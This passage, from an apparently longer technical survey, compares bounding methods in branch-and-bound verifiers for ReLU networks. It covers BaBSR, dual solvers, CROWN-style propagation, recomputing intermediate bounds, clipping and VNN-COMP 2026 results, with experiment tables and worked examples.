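Most comparisons between verifiers change several components at once, so they can't show how much the final bound contributed. In 2021 De Palma and colleagues changed only the final bound in BaBSR, the search that Bunel and colleagues had built around an LP solver. They tried five ways of bounding its subproblems and kept the same rule for choosing splits and the same method for intermediate bounds. After every split, BaBSR recomputes the intermediate bounds with both interval propagation and Wong and Kolter's method, and keeps the better result for each layer.

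The test problems were the OVAL dataset, a selection from problems that Lu and Kumar had collected: 100 properties for each of the CIFAR-10 networks Base, Wide and Deep. Each property states that no change of at most ε per pixel makes the network prefer one particular wrong label. Lu and Kumar set ε separately for each image, by binary search, to reach a chosen level of difficulty for BaBSR with its LP solver. The dataset therefore has few properties that an LP proves at the root and few on which LPs make no progress, and the results might differ on either kind. (Deep has 6,756 ReLUs by the layer sizes that De Palma and colleagues list. The figure of 3,756 in Xu and colleagues' paper seems to be a slip.)

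### Five final bounds in BaBSR

Gurobi solved the triangle LP on six cores of an Intel i7-6850K, working on several subproblems in parallel. The other four methods ran on an Nvidia Titan Xp, in batches of 300 subproblems for Base and 200 for Wide and Deep. Three were dual solvers. The proximal method ran for 100 iterations per subproblem, the supergradient method for 160, and Lagrangian relaxation for 260, which the researchers chose so that all three would take roughly equal time. Each dual solver started from the parent's multipliers. The fourth GPU method, propagation with fixed slopes, computed both the CROWN and the Wong-Kolter bound and kept the better one.

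Each search had a time limit of one hour, and searches that timed out counted as 3,600 seconds in the average. The last column below is the average time divided by the average number of subproblems.

| Network | Final bound | Time (s) | Subproblems | Timed out | Time per subproblem (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | LP (Gurobi) | 1,352 | 7,014 | 25% | 193 |
| Base | Proximal dual solver | 809 | 166,478 | 20% | 4.9 |
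| Base | Fixed-slope propagation | 2,418 | 725,628 | 66% | 3.3 |
| Wide | LP (Gurobi) | 1,237 | 2,737 | 17% | 452 |
| Wide | Proximal dual solver | 499 | 80,704 | 10% | 6.2 |
| Wide | Fixed-slope propagation | 3,043 | 736,415 | 84% | 4.1 |
| Deep | LP (Gurobi) | 783 | 848 | 7% | 923 |
| Deep | Proximal dual solver | 207 | 18,140 | 3% | 11.4 |
| Deep | Fixed-slope propagation | 2,055 | 382,353 | 53% | 5.4 |

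The proximal solver was the fastest method overall on all three networks. An LP took 40 times as long per subproblem as the proximal solver on Base and 81 times as long on Deep. By the break-even rule, the LP's tighter bounds would have had to replace between five and six levels of splitting, and they evidently replaced fewer. The proximal solver took only 1.5 times as long per subproblem as propagation on Base and Wide, and 2.1 times as long on Deep. Its tighter bounds needed to replace about one level of splitting at most, and they replaced much more than that.

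The choice of dual solver mattered less. The supergradient method was slightly faster than the proximal one on Base (776 seconds) and slower on the other two networks. Lagrangian relaxation was the slowest of the three on every network, but switching from it to the proximal method saved only about a fifth of the time even on Wide, where the difference was largest.

### Why the fastest bound saved so little time

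In the experiment without splitting, the dual solvers took about a thousand times as long as CROWN. Inside the search, CROWN's speed advantage shrank to a factor of 1.5 on Base, because the final bound is only part of the work on a subproblem. After a split in Base's first layer, BaBSR recomputes a lower and an upper bound for each of the 1,124 ReLUs in the later layers, which makes 2,248 intermediate bounds for every final bound. All five versions of the verifier had to compute these intermediate bounds, although they used a fast method for each one.

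We can estimate from the table how long the proximal solver's 100 iterations take per subproblem. If propagation's own final bound takes almost no time, then nearly all of its 3.3 milliseconds on Base went on work that the proximal solver also had to do. The iterations would then account for only the extra time the proximal solver took, about 1.5 milliseconds. The same subtraction gives 2 milliseconds on Wide and 6 on Deep. These estimates are rough because the two searches visited different subproblems and the amount of recomputation depends on which layer the verifier splits.

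So the experiment understates how fast propagation can be. A verifier that keeps the root's intermediate bounds avoids most of the work the methods share, which makes the difference in time per subproblem much larger.

Propagation's bounds were also worse inside the search than the root experiment would suggest. With fixed slopes and no split multipliers, propagation ignores the split constraints. The decomposition accounts for them by restricting one copy of each split ReLU's input to the required sign, and its multipliers carry the effect to the rest of the network. De Palma and colleagues add that a dual solver can reuse results from the parent subproblem, whereas propagation starts from scratch each time.

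### What the averages leave out

With so many timeouts, the averages are hard to interpret. On Base, the properties that timed out contribute 2,376 of propagation's 2,418 seconds. Subtracting them leaves the average time for the properties that each method settled:

| Network | LP | Proximal dual solver | Fixed-slope propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 603 s (75 settled) | 111 s (80) | 123 s (34) |
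| Wide | 752 s (83) | 154 s (90) | 118 s (16) |
| Deep | 571 s (93) | 102 s (97) | 313 s (47) |

On settled properties, the proximal solver was about five times as fast as the LP on every network, while the overall averages suggest a factor of between 1.7 and 3.8. The comparison on settled properties isn't exact either, because each solver settled a different set. The proximal solver's set is larger and probably includes harder properties, which would raise its average time and understate its advantage.

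The proximal solver settled only five more properties than the LP on Base, seven more on Wide and four more on Deep. These small gains are not very surprising, because in a balanced tree, five times the speed lets the verifier go only about two levels deeper in the same hour.

Timeouts also distort the subproblem counts because, as in the earlier test of split multipliers, the count for a run that times out includes only the subproblems bounded within the hour. If two methods both time out on a property, the ratio of their counts is the ratio of their speeds. Propagation can bound about 1.1 million subproblems in an hour at 3.3 milliseconds each, so the 66 properties on which it timed out account for nearly all of its average of 725,628. The full trees for those properties could be many times larger than the counts.

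The other confound is the hardware. The four GPU methods shared a device, so the comparisons between them are fair. The LP ran on six CPU cores, so its times reflect both the algorithm and the machine. The previous section's estimate of 240 cores was for equal throughput on Base, but Gurobi's trees are smaller, so it would need far fewer cores to finish in the same time. The gap on settled properties was a factor of 5.4, which about 33 cores would close if speed grew in proportion to the number of cores. The experiment therefore shows that the LP was slower on the hardware of the time, but not that exact LP bounds waste computation.

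Xu and colleagues' runs on a single CPU core, mentioned earlier, avoid this problem. In those runs, propagation with optimised slopes beat BaBSR with LPs and was competitive even with a verifier that solved LPs and used a GPU to help choose splits.

### Larger networks

De Palma and colleagues also tested two larger CIFAR-10 networks trained with COLT, a method for making networks robust. One has 16,643 ReLUs and 82 properties, which allow changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. The other has 49,411 ReLUs and 56 properties, which allow changes of up to 8/255. Each property holds if no allowed change switches the network's label to any other label.

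One method in this test encoded the whole problem exactly as a mixed-integer program (MIP) and ran Gurobi's own branch and bound on it. Another was BaDNB, De Palma and colleagues' complete verifier. BaDNB also uses the proximal solver, but it chooses splits by a better rule, computes intermediate bounds only at the root and adjusts the number of iterations during the search.

| Verifier | 2/255: time (s) | Subproblems | Settled (of 82) | 8/255: time (s) | Subproblems | Settled (of 56) |
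|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIP (Gurobi) | 1,353 | 103 | 61 | 1,611 | 462 | 35 |
| BaBSR, LP | 1,314 | 32 | 61 | 1,461 | 310 | 36 |
| BaBSR, proximal | 842 | 17,979 | 64 | 1,249 | 55,653 | 37 |
| BaDNB | 211 | 2,064 | 78 | 667 | 17,255 | 48 |

At 2/255 the MIP solver needed about 100 subproblems on average and the proximal version of BaBSR about 18,000, yet the MIP solver took 60% longer. Dividing time by subproblems gives 13 seconds per subproblem for the MIP solver and 40 for BaBSR with LPs, which at that rate can process only 90 in an hour. The small counts are therefore partly a result of slow LPs and are not evidence of very tight bounds.

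The last two rows show that the choice of final bound accounts for only part of the improvement. Replacing the LP with the proximal solver settled three more properties at 2/255 and one more at 8/255, and BaDNB's other changes then settled another 14 and 11. On Deep, the new final bound cut the average time from 783 seconds to 207, and the other changes cut it to 10.5. The two kinds of change aren't independent, though, because BaDNB's rule for choosing splits depends on computing many bounds quickly.

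### Propagation with better slopes and multipliers

De Palma and colleagues' experiment tested propagation in its weakest form. The versions that optimise their slopes did much better.

In 2020 Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with one that combined BaBSR with the decomposition dual. Both used BaBSR's approach to choosing splits and ran on one core of an Intel i7-7700K and one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, so this is close to a controlled comparison between optimised slopes and a dual solver. The labels "easy", "medium" and "hard" mean that BaBSR with LPs had needed less than 800 seconds, 800 to 2,400 seconds, or more than 2,400 seconds.

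| Properties | Dual solver: time (s) | Subproblems | Optimised slopes: time (s) | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 15.7 | 1,371 | 11.9 | 2,589 |
| Base, medium | 51.9 | 6,482 | 42.0 | 9,233 |
| Base, hard | 628.0 | 91,880 | 633.9 | 96,755 |
| Wide | 510.6 | 45,855 | 375.2 | 53,481 |
| Deep | 230.1 | 6,721 | 81.6 | 1,439 |

Both GPU methods were much faster than BaBSR with LPs, which on one core averaged 522 seconds on the easy properties and about 2,900 on Deep. Optimised slopes were the faster GPU method on four of the five sets, but the reason differed between sets. On the easy properties of Base, the verifier using them bounded almost twice as many subproblems as the other GPU method, but at two and a half times the speed. On Deep, it took 1.7 times as long per subproblem but needed fewer than a quarter as many. It probably needed fewer because Xu and colleagues' slopes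 also tighten the intermediate bounds, which matters more in a deeper network, where looseness builds up over more layers.

Split multipliers improved results further the next year. Wang and colleagues published average times for several verifiers on the 100 OVAL properties per network, with a one-hour limit. The share of properties that timed out is in brackets.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
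|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with LPs | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| Propagation, optimised slopes | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| BaDNB | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR's split rule | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, BaDNB's split rule | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

β-CROWN with BaDNB's split rule settled over 90% of the properties on each network within ten seconds. It averaged about half of BaDNB's time or less on Base and Wide, and slightly more than half on Deep. On Deep, where neither verifier timed out, β-CROWN needed 41 subproblems on average and BaDNB 368. This ninefold difference saved less than half the time, because trees this small leave most of the GPU idle.

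Wang and colleagues timed their own verifier, β-CROWN, on an Nvidia RTX 3090 but took the other verifiers' times from earlier reports. BaDNB's times came from a Titan Xp, which is three years older. On Base, β-CROWN bounded about 1,760 subproblems per second and BaDNB about 124, but an unknown part of that difference is due to the newer GPU.

The speedup also depends on the LP baseline. The paper claims a speedup of up to three orders of magnitude over LP-based search, and on Deep the averages in the table differ by a factor of 480. De Palma and colleagues' six-core version of the same LP search took 783 seconds on Deep, which reduces the factor to about 140.

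### Competition results in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN, which combines propagation with branch and bound, won the annual competition in 2025 and again in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, with Vibecheck from Stony Brook University second and PyRAT from the French research organisation CEA third. NeuralSAT, second in 2025, came fourth.

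Too many other things affect this ranking for it to be a test of bounding methods. A tool gets 10 points for either a proof or a counterexample, and it may find a counterexample without computing any lower bound. There is no bonus for speed, so a proof that takes a second scores the same as one that uses all the available time. Each benchmark has equal weight, so a tool that can't read some of the networks loses points for reasons unrelated to its bounds. The penalty for a wrong answer is 150 points, so a few programming errors can outweigh a large advantage in tightness.

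Time limits are also much shorter than the hour that De Palma and colleagues allowed. A benchmark may use up to six hours in total, which averages 3.6 minutes per property if it has 100 properties. Developers choose both their tool's settings and its machine. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a GPU and 32 virtual processors. The other three ran on one at the same price with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and finished 9th, 11th and 12th. They differ from the leaders in many other ways, so we can't tell from their rankings whether CPUs are at a disadvantage.

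According to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues' report, the winner combines optimised slopes, split multipliers and cutting planes to compute bounds. For smaller networks it can also use a mixed-integer solver with intermediate bounds from optimised slopes, unlike the mixed-integer solver in the COLT experiment, whose intermediate bounds on large networks were looser. Wang and colleagues had already found exact solvers useful on small networks in 2021. For a group of fully connected digit classifiers, they gave 80% of the time budget to a mixed-integer solver, which tightened some of the intermediate bounds before the search began.

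Zhou and colleagues made a more specific comparison for clipping, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, and reported an 880-fold speedup over Gurobi. They replaced the GPU solver in their own search with Gurobi, which they stopped after ten simplex iterations. This keeps the rest of the search fixed, as De Palma and colleagues did, but it again compares a CPU program with a GPU program.

### A case where exact bounds on a CPU were faster

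*Fit-LRP* reports the opposite result. A verifier that solves LPs on one CPU core finished before α,β-CROWN did on a GPU. That verifier's LPs are much smaller than the triangle LP and solve a different problem.

The paper is about physical systems under automatic control, where the inputs of interest often form a region with slanted sides or a hole in the middle. Standard propagation encloses that region in a box, computes a linear bound on the function and takes the bound's worst value over the box. That value may lie in a corner of the box outside the region. Fit-LRP changes only the last step. It divides the region into convex pieces with flat sides, solves one LP per piece and takes the worst result. Each LP solves very quickly because its variables are the system's inputs, and the systems in the paper's tests have four or eight.

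In one test, a spacecraft approaches a dock. The property holds if a function stays negative, so here the verifier needs an upper bound below 0. For some of the conditions, the box gives an upper bound of +23.1, in a corner outside the spacecraft's permitted states. The LP gives −0.82 and proves each of these conditions without a split. α,β-CROWN with Clip-and-Verify, which uses the slanted sides only approximately, needed six subproblems for each.

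The two larger tests involve a robot arm and a model of an epidemic. In both, the researchers divide the set of possible states into thousands of regions and prove the property separately in each. All four methods split the range of one input at a time.

| Method | Arm: subproblems | Arm: time (s) | Epidemic: subproblems | Epidemic: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-and-Verify, GPU, all states at once | 56.5 million | 27,205 | 127.3 million | 25,665 |
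| Clip-and-Verify, one CPU core, by region | 303,942 | 9,701 | 474,538 | 6,078 |
| The same, with Fit-LRP's last step | 167,795 | 8,806 | 366,869 | 5,791 |
| Fit-LRP in a simple search, one CPU core | 135,290 | 8,253 | 38,356 | 4,178 |

In the paper's headline comparison, between the first and last rows, one CPU core was 3.3 times as fast as the GPU on the arm and 6.1 times as fast on the epidemic. But the GPU had a harder problem because it had to treat all the states together. Dividing the states into regions, without any LPs, already made one core 2.8 times as fast as the GPU on the arm and 4.2 times as fast on the epidemic (second row). The paper acknowledges that this division provides much of the advantage, but it does not include a GPU run that works region by region, which would have been a fairer baseline.

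The second and third rows differ only in the exact last step. On the arm, this step cut the number of subproblems by 45% but the time by only 9%. On the epidemic, the reductions were 23% and 5%. Most regions are easy, and much of the time probably goes to fixed work on each region, which a tighter bound can't reduce.

The effect was much larger on the arm's hardest region, where the property holds by a margin of only 0.000053. There the exact step reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of 19, from 36,372 to 1,890. Each subproblem took about twice as long, so the total time fell by a factor of about 10, from 103 seconds to 10.4.

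This evidence applies to a narrow class of problems. The systems have at most eight inputs, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. When the input region is a box, as in the image benchmarks, the closed formula for the last step is exact, so the LP would return the same value. The method also needs someone to divide the region into convex pieces, which the paper describes as an unresolved difficulty for more complex systems. The paper was still under review when it appeared.

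## Recomputing intermediate bounds after a split

BaBSR spends much of its time recomputing intermediate bounds after every split, but a valid proof doesn't require this. A child subproblem's inputs are a subset of its parent's, so the parent's ranges also hold for the child. Recomputing can still help because the child's true ranges may be narrower. A narrower range lowers the linear upper bound on an unstable ReLU, which can raise the final bound. If the new range no longer includes both signs, the verifier doesn't have to split that ReLU.

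Recomputing the intermediate bounds doesn't change the bound at the root, where no split has happened yet. Like the split multipliers, it increases how much each split tightens the bound.

### Which ranges a split can change

A split makes one ReLU linear, which affects only later layers, since the ReLU's output goes nowhere else. De Palma and colleagues count the work on this basis. If layer j has nⱼ ReLUs and L is the last hidden layer, a split in layer k calls for

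2(nₖ₊₁ + … + n_L)

new bounds, a lower and an upper one for each ReLU in every later layer. For their three networks, the layer sizes give these totals:

| Network | Split in the first layer | Split in the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,248 | 200 |
| Wide | 4,296 | 200 |
| Deep | 9,416 | 5,320 |

Each of these bounds takes a backward pass of its own, though a shorter one than the final bound needs.

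The amount of recomputation therefore depends on the layer in which the verifier splits. De Palma and colleagues tried a variant of BaBSR's split rule that tended to pick earlier layers on the Deep network. It reduced the average number of subproblems from 15,443 to 13,573, but the average time rose from 234 to 256 seconds because each split required more new intermediate bounds.

A split also removes inputs, and this can change ranges anywhere in the network, including the layer of the split itself. Zhou and colleagues give an example with x₁ between −1 and 2, x₂ between −2 and 1, and two ReLUs in the same layer, whose inputs are

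z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6, which ranges from −2 to 22

z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7, which ranges from −13 to 5.

Suppose the verifier fixes the first ReLU as inactive. The condition x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 ≤ 0 can hold only if x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least 5/7. On this smaller box, z₂ is at most −19/7, so the same split also makes the second ReLU inactive. Plain propagation would miss this because it doesn't account for the inputs that the split rules out.

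### Five subproblems instead of seven

A small network with skip connections (links that bypass a layer) shows what a refresh can save. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and

a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)

y = a + x₂ − 0.5

f = 1 + a − max(y, 0).

The true minimum of f is 0.5, at x₂ = 1. At the root, y ranges from −1.5 to 2.5, so the cap on the second ReLU is 0.625y + 0.9375. This gives

f ≥ 0.375 + 0.375a − 0.625x₂,

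and the LP's minimum is −0.25, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, where a = 0.

Suppose the verifier splits the first ReLU and keeps the root's range for y. The LP's worst input has x₁ + x₂ = 0, so it belongs to both children, and both bounds stay at −0.25. The verifier then has to split the second ReLU in each child, which proves all four grandchildren and brings the total to seven subproblems.

Now suppose it refreshes the range of y. In the inactive child a is 0, so y is just x₂ − 0.5 and can't exceed 0.5. The cap falls to 0.25y + 0.375, and

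f ≥ 0.75 − 0.25x₂ ≥ 0.5,

which proves the child without another split. In the active child, y = x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5, and over the inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 it still ranges from −1.5 to 2.5. The refresh gains nothing there, so the verifier splits that child and finishes with five subproblems.

In the active child, plain propagation would even give y a worse lower bound, −3.5, because it minimises over the whole box. A verifier that recomputes bounds this way should therefore keep the old bound wherever it is tighter.

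Recomputing the intermediate bounds avoids computing two final bounds but adds four intermediate ones, two in each child. It reduces the total work only if an intermediate bound takes less than half as long to compute as a final bound.

A better choice of split would have saved more. If the verifier starts with the second ReLU, the inactive child has f = 1 + a, which is at least 1. In the active child a cancels out and leaves f = 1.5 − x₂, which is at least 0.5. This proof takes three subproblems and no refresh. (The active child also shows that a split can narrow a range in an earlier layer. Since y ≥ 0 there, x₁ + x₂ can't fall below −0.5, whereas at the root it could reach −2.)

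### Refreshing everywhere or only at the root

De Palma and colleagues tested the choice in 2021 on the OVAL properties, using an Nvidia Titan Xp and a one-hour limit per property. Every search used the proximal solver for the final bound and BaDNB's rule for choosing splits. In the table, "loose" means the better of interval propagation and Wong and Kolter's method at each layer, as in BaBSR. "CROWN" means the better of CROWN and Wong and Kolter's method. The last column is the average time divided by the average number of subproblems.

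| Network | Intermediate bounds | Time (s) | Subproblems | Timed out | Time per subproblem (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Loose, after every split | 527 | 94,959 | 11% | 5.5 |
| Base | CROWN, after every split | 385 | 56,824 | 7% | 6.8 |
| Base | CROWN, root only | 329 | 97,219 | 7% | 3.4 |
| Wide | Loose, after every split | 246 | 21,429 | 6% | 11.5 |
| Wide | CROWN, after every split | 248 | 15,750 | 6% | 15.8 |
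| Wide | CROWN, root only | 230 | 43,953 | 6% | 5.2 |
| Deep | Loose, after every split | 31.5 | 1,704 | 0% | 18.5 |
| Deep | CROWN, after every split | 18.0 | 490 | 0% | 36.6 |
| Deep | CROWN, root only | 11.4 | 534 | 0% | 21.4 |

Computing the ranges only at the root was fastest on all three networks. The comparison is clearest on Deep, because no search timed out there. Recomputing the CROWN ranges on Deep cut the number of subproblems by only 8%, while each subproblem took 1.7 times as long.

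Most of the apparent reduction in subproblems from refreshing, 42% on Base and 64% on Wide, comes from the timeouts. The root-only search takes 5.2 milliseconds per subproblem, or almost 700,000 subproblems in an hour, so the six Wide properties that timed out contribute about 41,000 to its average of 43,953. If each search ran at the same rate on the properties it settled as on those that timed out, refreshing reduced the number of subproblems on the settled properties by roughly a quarter on Wide and a seventh on Base.

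The timeouts also make the root-only search's time savings look smaller, because they add the same 216 seconds to both CROWN averages on Wide and 252 seconds to both on Base. Settled properties alone average 34 seconds with refreshing and 15 without it on Wide, and 143 seconds with refreshing and 83 without it on Base.

The method used for the ranges mattered more than how often the verifier computed them. On Deep, CROWN ranges computed once led to fewer than a third as many subproblems as loose ranges computed after every split. The exception was Wide, where replacing the loose ranges with CROWN after every split reduced the number of subproblems but made the search about 1% slower. (The paper's text says that this change saved time on all three networks.)

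The experiment tests only a simple kind of refresh, since neither CROWN nor Wong and Kolter's method can find narrower ranges like that of z₂ in the earlier example. A dual solver would capture more of the effect, but De Palma and colleagues rejected it for intermediate bounds because it would take up most of the running time. At the previous section's estimate of about 1.5 milliseconds per final bound for the proximal solver on Base, computing 2,248 intermediate bounds would take over 3 seconds per subproblem, about a thousand times as long as the root-only search spends. That is probably an overestimate, since the intermediate bounds involve fewer layers, but the solver would still be far slower.

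### Spending more time on the ranges at the root

If the ranges stay fixed, the verifier computes them once for all subproblems, so it can use a slower method. One such method, optimisation-based bound tightening, solves two optimisation problems for each neuron, one for each end of its range. It is common in mixed-integer models of neural networks, whose constraints contain the ranges.

Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, compared three ways of computing these ranges:

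- The "strong" ranges come from a mixed-integer program for each end, with a limit of one hour per bound.
- The "weak" ranges come from the LP relaxations of the same programs.
- The "naive" ranges come from a formula that gives every neuron in a layer the same range.

The experiments used 96 fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, in four shapes ranging from one hidden layer of 3,000 ReLUs to ten layers of 100. Gurobi computed the ranges on four CPU cores. The LP ranges were close to the exact ones in most cases and took much less time to compute, but the difference grew exponentially from layer to layer. In the worst case, on a ten-layer network, the LP bound was twice the exact one. This growth is expected because each layer's relaxation uses the ranges of the layers before it. The LP is exact in the first layer, where nothing needs relaxing.

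Badilla and colleagues then used each set of ranges in a mixed-integer model for finding a small change to an image that alters its label. They ran ten instances per configuration, each with a one-hour limit. The solver reached optimality on the most instances with the strong ranges, followed by the weak and then the naive ones. When instances solved to within 1% of the optimum are also counted, the weak ranges did better overall. The strong ranges were best on the deepest networks, the weak ones beat them on networks with two layers of 800, and the naive ones worked about as well as either on the shallow networks.

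These solving times exclude the time spent computing the ranges. This favors the strong ranges, yet they didn't always give the fastest solves. With only ten instances per configuration, some of the differences may be due to chance. The naive formula is also a weak baseline because it combines the largest upper bound in a layer with the largest total weight of any neuron in the next, which makes it looser than interval propagation. The study doesn't include linear bound propagation.

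Badilla and colleagues suggest using the naive formula in the first layers, LPs in the middle and mixed-integer programs in the deepest layers. Interval propagation would suit the first layer better than the naive formula, because it is exact there and takes little computation.

### Refreshing only the ranges that matter

A verifier can also recompute only a few intermediate bounds in each subproblem and reuse the root's values for the rest. De Palma and colleagues suggested in their conclusion that using dual solvers selectively for intermediate bounds could improve verification further. The verifier would need a quick way to identify which intermediate bounds make the final bound loose.

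One such measure is the intercept score, which comes from BaBSR's rule for choosing splits. A ReLU's cap is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the distance is −ul/(u − l). If the ReLU's coefficient in the backward pass has the sign that selects the cap, the score is this distance times the coefficient's absolute value. Otherwise, the score is 0. The score measures how much the cap can loosen the final bound.

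In the network with skip connections, the second ReLU has a score of 0.9375 at the root. The first ReLU's coefficient is 0.375. Because this is positive, propagation uses the ReLU's lower line instead of the cap, and its score is 0. Picking the highest score therefore means recomputing the range of y, which is what proved the inactive child. The score was originally meant for choosing splits, and using it that way would also put the first split on the second ReLU, which leads to the proof with three subproblems.

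Zhou and colleagues use this score to pick the neurons whose ranges they tighten in each subproblem.

### Optimising the intermediate and final bounds together

Another approach is to let the final bound determine how to tighten the ranges. In the inactive child of the skip-connection network, suppose y lies between −1.5 and some upper end u of at least 0.5. The final bound is then

1 − 2u/(u + 1.5).

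The bound is −0.25 with the root's value of u = 2.5 and 0.5 with u = 0.5. It is positive when u is below 1.5. Its derivative with respect to u is −3/(u + 1.5)², so a program can calculate how much a small decrease in u would raise the bound.

In joint optimisation, u is computed by a backward pass with its own slopes and split multipliers. The program differentiates the final bound with respect to those variables, through u, and gradient ascent updates all of them at once. If a range has no effect on the final bound, its variables have zero gradient and do not change.

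Recomputing the ranges after a split can let propagation give a tighter bound than an LP that keeps the root's ranges. For the inactive child, that LP gives −0.25 even when solved exactly, while propagation with a new range for y gives 0.5. An LP with the same new range would also give 0.5, so the advantage comes from the range and not from how the verifier computes the final bound.

The drawback is the amount of computation per step. After a split in the first layer of Base, each step needs 2,248 more backward passes if every range in the later layers changes too, so 20 steps need about 45,000 more. Zhou and colleagues consider this too much computation to be practical.

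In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Deep, where the trees were too small to fill the GPU, joint optimisation reduced the average number of subproblems from 100 to 41, but the average time rose from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds.

### Clipping with constraints the verifier already has

Zhou and colleagues developed clipping to avoid most of these backward passes. When propagation computes the root's ranges, it produces two linear functions of the input for each neuron, a lower bound and an upper bound on the neuron's value. Their verifier stores these functions for the unstable neurons. After a split, it reuses them, minimizing the lower bound or maximizing the upper bound over a smaller set of inputs.

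The split provides the constraint. If a neuron in a deep layer must have z ≥ 0, and the stored upper function gives z ≤ g·x + h, then every input in the subproblem satisfies g·x + h ≥ 0. A branch with several splits has several such constraints.

Relaxed clipping uses these constraints to shrink the box. For each input coordinate, it sets the other coordinates to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves for a bound on the remaining coordinate. In the example with z₁ and z₂, this gives x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 5/7. The verifier then evaluates all the stored functions on the smaller box. If a coordinate's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the subproblem is empty and the verifier discards it.

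Complete clipping optimises a neuron's stored function directly under the constraints. With one constraint, it finds the exact optimum by the calculation described earlier, which is equivalent to the greedy algorithm for the fractional knapsack problem. With several constraints, it optimises each multiplier in turn while holding the others fixed. The resulting bound is valid but not always optimal.

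On the skip-connection network, complete clipping gives a tighter range for y than keeping the old one, but a looser range than a full refresh. The stored upper function for y is 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5, whose maximum over the box is 2.5. In the inactive child, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Relaxed clipping leaves the maximum at 2.5 because each input can still take any value between −1 and 1. Complete clipping lowers it to 1.5, at x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, and the final bound rises from −0.25 to 0, just short of a proof. A full refresh lowers the maximum to 0.5 because it replaces the first ReLU with 0, while the stored function still contains that ReLU's linear upper bound.

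Zhou and colleagues say that, for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, propagating the bounds again can take 10 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.3 seconds for evaluating the stored functions on a new box. De Palma and colleagues refreshed the ranges and bounded the output in an average of 16 milliseconds on Wide, which has the same layer sizes. Their use of fixed slopes and large batches probably accounts for much of the difference, so the ratio of about 30 between Zhou and colleagues' two times is more informative than the times themselves.

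### What clipping saved

When the verifier splits the input region, it can also get a constraint from the parent's final bound. That bound is a linear function of the input, and the property already holds wherever the function is positive, so the verifier only has to check the rest of the region in the child subproblems. Zhou and colleagues clip after each split instead of before it, so that the verifier applies the parent's constraint to each child's box. On lsnc, this change of order reduced the number of subproblems under relaxed clipping from 92 million to 66 million.

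The table shows the change relative to α,β-CROWN without clipping on three benchmarks with input splits. The acasxu benchmark consists of collision-avoidance networks for aircraft.

| Benchmark | Relaxed: subproblems | Relaxed: time | Complete: subproblems | Complete: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | −53% | −15% | −96% | −27% |
| acasxu | −64% | −46% | −79% | −40% |
| nn4sys | −48% | −26% | −52% | +80% |

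The paper's headline figure of 96% fewer subproblems comes from lsnc, where the search took about a quarter less time. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems, but the search took almost twice as long as without clipping. The times without clipping seem to come from the 2024 competition, so different hardware may explain part of the changes in time, but not the changes in the number of subproblems.

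Complete clipping helped most on long searches. In one task, the verifier had to prove that a network keeps a simulated quadrotor stable over a large set of states. Without clipping, the search ran out of time after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping took 22 hours with 1.1 billion. The average time per subproblem was about the same for both, so the total time fell roughly in proportion to the number of subproblems. On a version with a larger set of states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

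The gains were smaller with ReLU splits. Zhou and colleagues ran β-CROWN on the same hardware with and without clipping. The times below are averages over the properties that each version proved.

| Benchmark | Proved without clipping | Time (s) | Proved with clipping | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 29.4 | 22 | 28.2 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 9.2 | 63 | 6.1 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 8.2 | 126 | 6.6 |
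| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 8.7 | 140 | 9.5 |

The versions with clipping proved more properties, and the additional ones were probably harder, which would raise the average times. The comparison is fairer on a CIFAR-10 network where both versions verified 45.5% of the images, and clipping reduced the average time from 5.3 to 1.4 seconds. Clipping also works with activation functions other than ReLU. On a vision transformer, an image network with several other nonlinear operations, it cut the number of subproblems by nearly 45% and raised the share of properties proved from 59% to 61%.

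### What verifiers do by default

According to Zhou and colleagues, the usual practice for ReLU splits in 2025 was still to compute the intermediate ranges once, at the root, for example by propagation with optimised slopes. They were describing the field as a whole while presenting an alternative, so individual tools may differ. The practice agrees with the results of the 2021 experiment, and optimised slopes make the root's ranges tighter than the CROWN ranges in that experiment.

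After an input split, by contrast, each child has a smaller input box and the verifier runs bound propagation on it anyway, so recomputing the intermediate bounds is part of the normal work on a subproblem.

With clipping, α,β-CROWN can also narrow the ranges during a search with ReLU splits. Zhou and colleagues recommend applying relaxed clipping in every subproblem because it takes little time. When a network has many unstable neurons, they recommend using complete clipping only on selected ones.

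## Starting a child's bound from its parent's solution

A child subproblem differs from its parent by a single split, so the slopes and multipliers that gave the parent's final bound are usually a good first guess for the child's. Starting from them is called a warm start, while a cold start uses a standard choice, such as CROWN's slopes. A warm start usually saves steps, but the verifier has to store the slopes and multipliers of every subproblem on its list.

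### A poor start costs time, not correctness

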